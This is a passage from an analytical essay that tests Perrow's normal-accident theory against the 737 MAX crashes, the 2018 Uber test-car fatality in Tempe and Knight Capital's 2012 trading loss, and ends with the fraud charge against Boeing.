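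*The 737 MAX disaster as an organizational failure*, a post on the philosopher Daniel Little's blog Understanding Society, attributes the crashes to engineers with too little influence, managers who favoured cost and speed, and a regulator that deferred to the company. He argues that these produced a control system that could fail in foreseeable conditions. Little relied on press reports from the first months after the second crash and called his account preliminary. The international panel and the House committee later supplied better evidence for much of it, although the panel was more cautious about motives. The committee's Democratic majority staff called the 346 deaths preventable and blamed faulty technical assumptions, poor transparency at Boeing and grossly insufficient oversight.

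### The four questions

| Question | Before the first crash | Between the crashes | Reading the facts favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did several parts fail independently? | Yes | Yes, but fewer | Perrow's theory |
| Did anyone anticipate the interaction, or could someone have done so? | In part, and tests could have revealed the rest | Yes | Organizational failure |
| Could the crew understand events in time? | Not reliably | Only in part | Perrow's theory, more weakly for the second crash |
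| Were those responsible trying hard to be safe? | Probably not hard enough | Not hard enough, given what they knew | Organizational failure |

The first two answers are connected. The reliance on one sensor counts as a failed design because Boeing had a reason to change it beforehand, but for the same reason, someone could have anticipated what would happen when the sensor failed. The evidence for counting the design as a second failure therefore also rules out a system accident. The Lion Air aircraft had other independent failures, such as the incomplete log, but these made it harder to discover or control an interaction that Boeing could have found in a simulator.

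Perrow's account of bewildered operators fits the Lion Air crew well. The pilots stopped MCAS for a while by extending the flaps, but nobody had told them why this helped. The crew of Ethiopian 302 understood more, since the first officer identified the right switches.

The fourth question is the hardest to answer for the period before the first crash. According to AirInsight (2020), a trade publication, the House report found that Boeing had inadequately addressed or dismissed concerns about MCAS raised by its own people. If managers with authority over the design understood those concerns and set them aside, Perrow's condition is not met. The evidence about individuals is less clear, because one person had asked about the sensor, another had reacted slowly in the simulator, and the chief engineer may not have understood either problem. But Boeing as a company was responsible for combining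 what they knew.

In the months between the crashes, knowledge of the danger was no longer scattered. Boeing and the FAA responded by issuing instructions, and Boeing began to change the software. But they let the aircraft keep flying with the pilots as the main protection against a fault that had just killed 189 people. Even if that risk was reasonable, the Ethiopian crash was not a system accident, because the FAA had described the interaction in writing four months earlier.

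## Operator error and the Uber test car in Tempe

Uber relied on one person, Rafaela Vasquez, to make up for anything its driving software could not yet do, much as Boeing relied on pilots to make up for a missing comparison between two sensors. Vasquez was looking down as the test car approached Elaine Herzberg, and she looked up only about a second before the impact. Perrow counts operators as components, so by his definitions Vasquez was a component that failed. But she was not the only one, and a component can fail because someone gave it a job it could not do reliably.

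### From detection to impact

The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At 9:58 p.m. the car, a modified Volvo XC90, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, travelling at about 44 mph on a lit road. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, the division developing the driving system, had equipped the car with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across the road 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. Brick paving on the median beside the crash site looked like a path, but there were signs against crossing there.

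The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of that kind of object. The software normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of moving along the lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
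|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her |
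| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; delay ends and an alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez takes the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed a little, but only because the software was preparing for a right turn at the next intersection. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Every time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it no longer knew which way the object was moving. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to build a new history, it predicted that Herzberg would move along the left lane, as a car or a cyclist would. It did not predict that she would walk across the road until 1.2 seconds before impact. In a later simulation by Uber, a version of the software that kept the history braked more than four seconds before the point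 of impact.

The software also did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict that someone would cross if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian and measured their speed, but it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. In one passage the NTSB attributes this failure to the lack of a crosswalk, but its detailed description of the software supports a narrower claim, that being away from a crosswalk affected the path the software predicted for a pedestrian and not whether it could recognize one.

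### The delay before emergency braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car had to decelerate at more than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or increase its deceleration by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during the delay, but no sound or light signalled that it had begun. Uber said it wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms.

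After the delay, the software braked up to its limit only if that would prevent the collision. If braking that hard would not prevent it, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually.

Removing the delay alone would have made the collision slightly less severe but would probably not have prevented it. If the software had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 43 mph, and the deceleration had built up at the maximum rate Uber allowed, the car would have slowed by roughly ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph. It would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. Uber's limit on how quickly the brakes could build up force mattered at least as much as the delay, and the failure to predict Herzberg's path mattered more than either.

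### The braking system that Uber switched off

The XC90 came with a Volvo system that warns the driver of a likely collision and then brakes automatically. It switched off whenever Uber's software was controlling the car. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not able to prioritize one command over another if they conflicted. Engineers solved both problems within nine months of the crash.

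For the investigation, Volvo simulated 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Volvo had a stake in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The XC90 either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

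In the simulations where the pedestrian escaped, the car only had to slow down enough for her to get clear. The police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk another 2.1 feet to be safe (Macrae, 2022, *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*). That takes about half a second at normal walking speed.

### One operator, rarely checked

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, ready to take over, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet that made the recording simpler. It told investigators that the change allowed it to run more cars. The operator now had more to do, sometimes had to look away from the road at the tablet, and no longer had a colleague in the car who might notice a hazard or object to phone use.

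Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at recordings of Vasquez before the crash.

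*Death By Uber 1*, by the human factors analyst Marc Green, draws on a 2022 Wired article to report that some Uber employees worried a lone operator would get bored and distracted. They proposed random checks of the video, but Uber did not carry them out. A few days before the crash, a supervisor urged the company to bring back the second person because cars with one operator were often returning with damage. This would be important evidence, but it is second-hand, and the NTSB does not mention the supervisor's warning.

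Uber's test division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations did that job too, without experience in safety management. Uber also had a policy of testing operators for drugs, but it never tested Vasquez, even after the crash. (A police officer who examined her at the scene found no reason to suspect drugs, and investigators ruled out impairment as a factor.)

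Arizona did little to make up for these gaps. It required no application, permit or safety plan for testing an automated car with a person inside. Seventeen days before the crash, the governor issued an order asking for a written statement about safety, but only from companies testing cars with nobody inside. The federal government invited developers to submit safety assessments but did not require or evaluate them.

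### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is a decline in how well a person monitors a machine that usually performs its task well. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial control rooms and in air traffic control, and investigators have found it in aviation accidents and in the grounding of a passenger ship. According to the NTSB's summary of the research, people are worse at detecting a machine's failures when it rarely fails.

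A more reliable machine therefore does not always make the machine and its operator safer together. Suppose a driving system makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 hours and its operator catches 95 percent of them, so that one gets through every 2,000 hours. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable, but the operator relaxes and catches only half of its mistakes, one still gets through every 2,000 hours.

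Vasquez had driven the test route 73 times with the software in control. If she had never needed to prevent a crash, that record would support only the claim that fewer than about 4 percent of laps require it (3/73, by the same rule as for software tests). That is far too weak to justify looking away, but 73 uneventful laps can easily feel like proof. Her employer had similar experience, since its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. In his statement on the crash, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, accused the company of complacency as well, for deciding that it no longer needed the second person.

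The camera showed that Vasquez spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down toward the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. On the previous lap, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for a car at the speed limit to travel a third of a mile.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that the phone was in her purse and that she was using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no such use. In the later account that Green gives, she was only listening to the show while she read work messages on another phone. The camera did not capture what she was looking at. If she was reading work messages, Uber would bear more of the responsibility for the distraction, but in either case she was not watching the road.

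Complacency helps to explain why she felt safe looking away. It is a less convincing explanation for the phone, which she took out of her backpack and put in the console about 15 minutes before the drive began. It is hard to keep one's mind from wandering, but she could easily have left the phone in her bag. The 18 other operators are some evidence, though, that Uber had a general problem and not just one careless employee.

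### Whether the probable cause contradicts the analysis

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk after taking methamphetamine as contributing factors.

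Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, calls this conclusion astonishing. He agrees with the investigators that people are poor at watching a reliable machine and that Uber put Vasquez in this position. He argues that if her inattention was the normal human response, the situation caused it, and the people who created the situation should come first among the causes. He suggests that investigators tend to name whoever was closest to the accident in time and place. As evidence, he cites a review of 27 accidents investigated by the NTSB, in 26 of which the agency had named a human cause.

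This is consistent, because a cause can have its own causes. A valve that sticks because of poor maintenance can still be the cause of an accident. Green's objection to the ranking is stronger. The analysis doesn't explain why Vasquez's inattention is the cause and Uber's decisions are only contributing factors, and many readers will remember only the cause. The NTSB's own recommendations suggest a different order. All six went to Uber, regulators and an association of state officials, and none concerned punishing or replacing careless operators.

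Several of Green's details are wrong. He criticizes the NTSB for leaving out the driving software's failure. The list of contributing factors does omit it, but three of the formal findings concern the software's limits, its braking design and the decision to disable Volvo's system. He quotes a passage that ends "Automation complacency!" as if it came from the investigators' analysis, but it comes from Landsberg's separate statement. He also writes that the software identified the pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, but it had classified her as a bicycle.

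Green also calls complacency a circular explanation, because it is inferred from the crash it is supposed to explain. But researchers can vary how often a machine fails and measure how many failures people miss. The video also showed Vasquez looking away long before the crash.

Green's boldest claim is that the operator's looking away "had no effect on the outcome". Herzberg wore dark clothes, approached from the side and crossed where drivers would not expect anyone, and Green thinks very few people supervising such a car would have reacted in time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond. The lower figure allows for a curve in the road that the car came out of 3.9 seconds before impact.

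The estimate seems cautious. It appears to subtract the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time remaining, but a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would at a steady speed. Braking from 44 mph at the 0.92 g that the police measured on that road, the car would stop in about 70 feet, a distance it would cover in 1.1 seconds without braking. After the curve, an operator would have had about 2.8 seconds to begin braking hard, instead of 1.9. She would have had even longer if she only needed to slow down enough for Herzberg to get clear.

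Whether she would have seen Herzberg soon enough is less certain. In a test four days later, a police officer driving the same car could see a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet away, but the officer was going 5 mph and presumably knew that someone would be there. Green is right that a crash was possible even with an attentive operator. But such an operator would have had a reasonable chance of avoiding it, while Vasquez had almost none because she looked up with one second left.

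### Macrae's five domains of risk

Carl Macrae, who studies risk in organizations, analyzed 48 public documents on the crash, including investigation reports, Uber's safety reviews and press articles. He grouped the problems into five domains and avoided the question of which cause should come first. The table gives an example of each domain from Tempe, but the last two examples are not Macrae's.

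| Domain | Source of risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | How the technical and social parts depend on and affect one another | A wrong classification prevented a correct prediction, which prevented early braking |
| Organizational | How people organize, staff and supervise the work | Uber replaced two operators with one |
| Technological | What the technology can and cannot do | The software lost an object's history when its classification changed |
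| Epistemic | What people know, and fail to know, about the system | Uber had recordings of Vasquez at work, but apparently nobody watched them |
| Cultural | Shared values, norms and habits | Uber had a drug-testing policy that it often did not follow |

The structural domain draws on Perrow's ideas of complexity and coupling. Macrae describes the software's failures as a cascade, in which each failure removed a chance to recover from the one before. He adds that Uber did not require new software to pass a fixed set of track tests before using it on public roads, so a programming weakness could quickly become a danger there.

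This is a good description of tight coupling, but it does not make the crash a system accident. Each step followed from a rule in Uber's design, and an engineer who knew the rules could have traced the sequence on paper. Macrae's epistemic domain is much broader than Downer's epistemic accident, because it includes ignorance that a company could easily have corrected.

The framework is a useful checklist for an investigator who might otherwise look no further than the operator's error. Macrae calls it provisional. He built it from this one crash, so the crash can't also be used to test it. The framework also gives no way to judge which of its five domains mattered most.

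### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, uses the term for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. Blaming them protects the system's reputation. The paper opens with the Tempe crash and develops the idea from Three Mile Island and the Air France crash of 2009. Less than two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline blamed it mainly on human error, while the control room's poor design got much less attention.

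Vasquez fits part of this description. Prosecutors charged her and not Uber, and a widely viewed video showed her looking down but none of the company's decisions. She had no say in setting the braking rules, disabling the Volvo system or removing her colleague, and the car's alarm sounded a fifth of a second before the crash.

Vasquez, however, had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, whose instruments had misled them. She had a clear view of the road and could take over at any time by steering or braking. Elish's concept is about blame that belongs elsewhere, but some of the blame in Tempe belongs to Vasquez. The concept is more useful here as a warning that focusing on her share of the blame can lead people to overlook Uber's.

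### The four questions

Several parts failed in Tempe, but their failures were only partly independent. The software's trouble with classifying Herzberg had nothing to do with Vasquez's phone. But its good performance on ordinary laps probably encouraged Vasquez to look away, so she was least reliable as a backup for the rare failures she was there to catch. Uber had also weakened several protections by disabling Volvo's automatic emergency braking, limiting its own system's emergency braking and removing the second operator.

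Uber had anticipated the essential parts of the sequence. It used motorized dummies to train operators to look out for people crossing outside crosswalks, yet its software did not assign such people the goal of crossing the road. It put an operator in the car because it expected the software to make mistakes, and it knew that some operators used their phones. Uber could have seen that a software mistake and an inattentive operator could together kill someone, even if nobody predicted that the classification would keep switching in this way. Landsberg considered everything about the crash predictable "except for the exact time and place".

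This accident did not involve the kind of bewildered operator Perrow describes. Vasquez did not have to understand the software, because braking for a person in the road is the right response whatever the computer is doing. She probably would have had time to brake if she had been watching.

Uber made some effort to be safe. It trained operators for three weeks, banned phones and dismissed some of those who used them. But after catching 18 operators breaking the ban, it did not begin regular checks, even though the cars already had cameras. It also left the safety of the whole test programme to a manager with no background in safety. By Perrow's definitions, Tempe was a component failure accident. Vasquez was one of the failed components, and Uber's organizational errors had made her failure more likely and more dangerous.

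## Tight coupling and the Knight Capital trading loss

The staff of Knight Capital had about 45 minutes to respond, far longer than the second or so Rafaela Vasquez had left when she looked up. Senior employees saw strange positions building up as soon as the stock market opened on 1 August 2012. Engineers began looking for the cause while the firm's computers kept trading, and one attempted repair made the problem worse.

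The main official account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013, Release No. 70694). Knight settled the case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

### The market maker and its router

A market maker is a firm that stands ready to buy and sell a stock, so other traders don't have to wait for someone who wants the opposite trade. It hopes to earn the difference between its buying and selling prices. Knight was a market maker and also passed orders from large brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E-Trade to the exchanges (AP, 2013). In 2011 and 2012 it accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares.

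An order router is a program that decides where to send an order and how to split it. Knight's router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from the firm's other systems and sent out smaller "child" orders to fill them. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router buys them 100 at a time, it has to stop after ten child orders have gone through. It can stop only if some part of the system counts the shares already bought and the router acts on the total.

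### An old function and a reused flag

In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code in the router. Power Peg originally used a counter to detect when a parent order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence of steps and did not test Power Peg afterwards. From then on, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders indefinitely if activated.

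Nothing activated Power Peg for seven years. Then the New York Stock Exchange announced a new programme for small investors' orders. The SEC approved it on 3 July 2012, to start on 1 August, which left firms four weeks to finish preparing. Knight wrote new code for SMARS and activated it with a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to each order. The same flag had formerly activated Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that "yes" would activate only the new code.

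From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed. The flag now activated the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

On the morning of 1 August, Knight received some orders for pre-market trading. Starting at 8:01, these orders caused one of its systems to send staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The missing code had caused this error, so the e-mails were a chance to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, and employees generally did not read them when they arrived.

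### Forty-five minutes of trading

When the market opened, the seven updated servers processed their orders correctly. The eighth sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but this information did not reach SMARS.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Parent orders that activated Power Peg | 212 |
| Trades | More than 4 million |
| Shares traded | More than 397 million |
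| Stocks affected | 154 |
| Net long position | About $3.5 billion in 80 stocks |
| Net short position | About $3.15 billion in 74 stocks |
| Final loss | More than $460 million |

That is nearly 1,500 trades a second, and an average of almost 1.9 million shares for each customer's order. A long position is shares the firm owns. In a short position, it has sold shares it does not own and will have to buy them later.

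Knight lost about 7 percent of the positions' value when it closed them by selling what it had bought and buying back what it had sold. Its own orders had moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price changed by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's website, describes what followed as a fire sale, in which Knight accepted low prices to reduce its risk quickly. Investors then put $400 million into Knight, and by July 2013 it had merged with another trading firm.

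### Why removing the new code made matters worse

While the orders were going out, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had received it. Returning to the last working version is a common and usually sensible response when trouble follows an update, but this update had been protecting those seven servers. Removing it left them with Power Peg, and because orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes", they began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

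If the orders were divided evenly among the servers, the repair exposed eight times as many orders to the fault. To undo the update safely, the engineers would also have had to stop the flagged orders from reaching SMARS. The flag worked only if the system that set it and the router that read it interpreted it the same way, and the engineers had reversed the change only in the router.

Knight's staff could have disconnected the router without knowing any of this. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures telling them when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, and that it relied mainly on its technology team to solve the problem while trading continued.

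### Coupling and complexity

Tight coupling explains the size of Knight's loss better than it explains the original mistake. Suppose a clerk worked from the same faulty instructions and kept buying after an order was full, but needed ten seconds to place each trade. In 45 minutes the clerk would make 270 unwanted trades. The fault would be just as hard to understand, but a supervisor would have time to notice it, and the firm could afford the loss. The SEC likewise writes that speed can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

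Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that held trades its systems could not match to an unfilled order. The unwanted shares accumulated there. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in less than a second. But the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the trading. Knight's main tool for monitoring risk depended on a person watching a screen that did not show the limits, so that person had to know them already. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy.

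Nor could Knight undo the trades. According to WatersTechnology's *SEC Outlines Tech Roundtable Agenda*, the regulator refused to reverse them.

Some of this tightness came from the market, where computers trade far faster than people can react, but the lack of an automatic stop was Knight's choice. One of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit, so the firm knew how to build such a control but had not applied it to SMARS. The manufacturer of the Three Mile Island reactor had a similar choice about how much time to give the reactor's operators.

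The faults were ordinary. The SEC names checks that could have caught the moved counter, the missed server and the unread e-mails. The other checks in the table follow from its description of the faults.

| Fault | Ordinary check or precaution |
|---|---|
| Knight left Power Peg in the router after 2003 | Delete code that is no longer in use |
| Knight moved the counter in 2005 | Test Power Peg again after the change |
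| Knight gave an old flag a new meaning | Confirm that the old function is gone before using the flag |
| A technician missed the eighth server | Have a second person compare all eight |
| Staff did not read the e-mails | Include these errors in routine monitoring |
| SMARS could send unlimited child orders | Compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it |

The Knight failure had some complexity in Perrow's sense. The flag connected a new function to one that had been out of use for nine years, much as a chafed wire connected a coffee maker to an airliner's warning lights. The account that held the unwanted shares also contained positions from other sources, so employees could not quickly tell where the unwanted shares were coming from. But Knight had created the connection through the flag on purpose, and anyone who listed the code on each server would have seen that one server's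 code was different.

### Whether Perrow's theory covers Knight's loss

Two months after the loss, the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, attributed it to "basic technology 101 issues" (Schapiro (2012), in *Introductory Remarks at SEC's Market Technology Roundtable*). Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman take nearly the opposite view in *Preventing Crashes*, which begins with Knight and cites Perrow. They conclude that the biggest risks to market stability now come from "unpredictable and unpreventable accidents".

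Schapiro's description fits the faults better, although a regulator has some interest in blaming a firm's engineering rather than the structure of a market it oversees. She did acknowledge that competition to release new products quickly may lead firms to test them less. Clearfield and his co-authors weaken their own claim by recommending that firms report software installation errors so that the industry can develop procedures to prevent catastrophic failures. If such procedures would work, accidents like Knight's can be prevented.

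*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) applies Perrow to automated trading in the most detail. Between 2017 and 2020, Min, Borch and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews with people at 141 institutions, mostly trading firms, banks and hedge funds. They also did fieldwork at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people whose trading strategies come from machine learning. They argue that automated markets are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, in Perrow's terms. Many firms trade the same securities in many places, and their programs respond to one another in ways that nobody can fully predict. The fastest programs respond within millionths of a second, which leaves people almost no time to intervene.

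Their main case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American markets lost $1 trillion in value in less than half an hour. A mutual fund had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth $4.1 billion. Other programs took the heavy selling as a sign that prices would fall further and sold too. Meanwhile, a technical failure delayed some of the New York Stock Exchange's public price data by more than 20 seconds. Many firms' programs compared the public data with a faster private feed, found that they disagreed, and stopped trading. For each firm this was a sensible precaution, but together the withdrawals left fewer buyers in a falling market. (The official investigation did not consider these pauses a dominant cause, and some later researchers disagree.)

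This is good evidence that markets can have system accidents. The harm came from a combination of many firms' reasonable decisions, which no firm could see from inside. Min and Borch also mention Knight's collapse as an accident at the level of a single firm, but their argument is weaker here. An old function, a flag and a missing counter, all inside Knight, were enough to make SMARS send its millions of orders, without any response from other firms' programs. The market determined how much the mistake cost, and other traders got better or worse prices because of it, but there was no general crash.

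Their proposed remedy also implies that Knight's loss was preventable. Partly to avoid collapses like Knight's, they recommend that trading firms adopt the habits of "high-reliability organizations", which run dangerous operations for long periods with few accidents. If the loss had been a true system accident, Perrow's theory would give little reason to expect this to work.

Tyler Capital is their example of such habits. In February 2017 a ship dragged its anchor across the two undersea cables that the firm used to monitor its trading in Chicago. The network company had laid them far apart so that a single event would not break both. The trading program ran on a computer next to the exchange and was unaffected. Tyler Capital was not losing money and had a slower way to monitor the program. But it decided this wasn't good enough and used its kill switch, which cancels all of a firm's outstanding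 orders.

Knight's staff, by contrast, kept trading while they could see that something was wrong. Yet even Tyler Capital took almost 30 minutes to use the switch. At Knight's average rate of loss, a delay that long would have cost about $300 million. Min and Borch think most firms would have reacted much faster to a failure of the trading program itself, but conclude that careful people probably need automatic controls to support them.

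An automatic stop can be dangerous if many firms withdraw from the market at once, as they did in the Flash Crash. This is a weak argument against giving SMARS an automatic stop, because the system normally handled only about 1 percent of trading in American shares.

### Allspaw's objection to the SEC's order

John Allspaw, an engineer who works on large websites, argues in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) that nobody should use the SEC's order to explain the accident. The post, on his blog Kitchen Soap, goes through much of the order paragraph by paragraph.

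A regulator compares what a firm did with what the rules required, so its findings are largely a list of things that people failed to do. Allspaw objects that such a list describes events that never happened and cannot show why the people involved acted as they did. He assumes that people do what makes sense to them given their goals, their information and the demands on their attention, a principle known as local rationality. The technician presumably believed that all eight servers had the new code, but the order does not explain why. It also leaves out whether the same e-mails had arrived on other days, when nothing was wrong, and why someone moved the counter in 2005. Allspaw points out that aviation has the NTSB to investigate accidents separately from the regulator, while the trading industry had no equivalent. Clearfield and his co-authors, one of whom used to investigate accidents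 for the NTSB, want similar investigations of market failures.

The online account *The Knight Capital Disaster* offers possible answers. Its writer relied partly on former employees and describes the story as second- or third-hand. In this version, the technician used a script to install the code on every server. One server was down for maintenance and refused the connection, but the script continued and reported success. The account also says that engineers reused the old flag because there was no room for a new one. It says SMARS had ten servers, while the SEC counted eight, so its details need confirmation.

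If the story about the script is true, it supports Allspaw, because a second technician who only read the script's report would also have believed that the installation had succeeded. To catch the error, that technician would have had to check the servers directly.

Allspaw is also right to be cautious about the e-mails. He asks whether the SEC's order would read differently if there had been one message, or 10,000. The SEC accepts that the messages were not alerts, and the words "Power Peg disabled" might have reassured someone who knew that Knight no longer used the function. The e-mails are weak evidence of carelessness, for the same reason Perrow gave when he defended the people who overlooked warnings before Three Mile Island.

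Allspaw's argument fails for the missing limits on SMARS. He claims that people judge whether controls were "reasonable" or "appropriate" by the outcome, so Knight's controls counted as adequate until the day they failed. A reader called JC replied under the post that the SEC had required such controls years earlier. The rule dates from November 2010, and most of it took effect in July 2011. It required firms to have controls that would stop orders exceeding a preset limit on the capital at risk. Allspaw answered that the rule left the choice of limit open. That is true, but Knight had no firm-wide limit that could stop orders automatically. Lacking one would have broken the rule just as clearly if Knight had lost only $1,000, which is the test Allspaw himself proposes for judgements distorted by hindsight.

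The part of the order that describes these limits may be the most valuable for prevention, though Allspaw skips it, remarking that "nothing in this section had much value in explanation or prevention". A limit on the router's output would have worked whether the technician was tired, misled by a script or careless. Investigators can recommend such a limit without first understanding everyone's reasons.

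He also asks repeatedly whether a review or a test guarantees safety. Neither does, but several imperfect checks can together make a failure much less likely. If a retest in 2005, a second look at the servers and proper monitoring of the e-mails each had an independent, even chance of revealing the problem, all three would have missed it only one time in eight.

Knight's loss does not fit the description of a component interaction accident well, although elsewhere in the post, Allspaw uses a remark by Leveson to suggest that it was one. By Leveson's definition, parts of the system had failed. Power Peg was supposed to stop when an order was full, but it had been unable to do so since 2005. The eighth server was supposed to have the new code but did not.

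### The four questions

The Knight loss meets Perrow's requirement of several independent failures more clearly than the Tempe crash does. Whoever moved the counter in 2005 had no connection to the technician who missed a server seven years later, and neither was responsible for the lack of an automatic stop.

Nobody seems to have predicted the whole sequence, but Knight had anticipated an important part of it. The firm planned to delete Power Peg so that the reused flag would not activate it. Its engineers therefore had reason to know what would happen on a server that kept the old code, even if they did not know that the counter no longer worked. They could have discovered the broken counter by sending one flagged test order to each server in a test environment. Runaway orders were even easier to foresee, since the SEC's rule existed to prevent them. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly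 $7.5 million when one of its desks accidentally used test data to produce real price quotes. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send erroneous orders.

The staff could not understand the fault in time, which fits Perrow's account of a system accident. But like an operator at Tempe, they had a safe action available. They could have disconnected SMARS, which would have left Knight with its existing positions but stopped them from growing. Clearfield and his co-authors suggest that firms hesitate to stop trading because market makers have a duty to keep quoting prices. This may be true in general, but nothing in the SEC's account indicates that this duty influenced anyone at Knight that morning.

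It is less clear whether Knight was trying hard to be safe. The company reviewed its controls when the rule took effect, and its chief executive believed that they complied. The SEC called the violations willful, but in securities law that means only that a firm knew what it was doing, even if it didn't know it was breaking a rule. There is no evidence here that managers knowingly disregarded a danger, as TEPCO's did. But in its reviews, Knight mostly confirmed that existing controls worked and never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Even if Knight was trying hard to be safe, the loss was not a system accident, because ordinary tests could have revealed the interaction. It was also not an epistemic accident in Downer's sense, because someone could have disproved the belief that all eight servers had the new code in a few minutes of checking.

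## Prosecutions, fines and lawsuits

The SEC could penalize Knight Capital without showing that anyone there had ignored a known danger, because the firm had broken a rule. In all three cases, prosecutors and regulators asked whether someone had deceived an official, neglected a duty or broken a rule. They did not have to decide whether the accident was a system accident in Perrow's sense. Their findings don't show which kind of accident it was, since an employee can lie before a system accident and a preventable accident can happen without anyone breaking the law.

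### The fraud charge against Boeing

On 7 January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States and filed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would postpone the case and drop it if Boeing kept certain promises. Boeing admitted the conduct and agreed to a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines and a $500 million fund for the victims' families, according to DW's *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle US criminal probe* (2021). The penalty was less than a tenth of the total. Paul Cassell, the lead lawyer for a group of the families, says in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge O'Connor Rules that the Boeing 737 MAX Crashes Victims' Families Represent* that Boeing already owed the airlines their share under its contracts.

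Prosecutors alleged that two Boeing employees misled the FAA group that sets pilots' training requirements, so the group relied on incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep those requirements low because it had promised customers that pilots qualified on the previous 737 would not need extra simulator training.

Boeing would have been just as guilty if neither aircraft had crashed, because the crime was complete once its employees had deceived the FAA. The charge did not cover the decision to let a single sensor control MCAS, which did more to cause the crashes than anything the employees told the FAA group.

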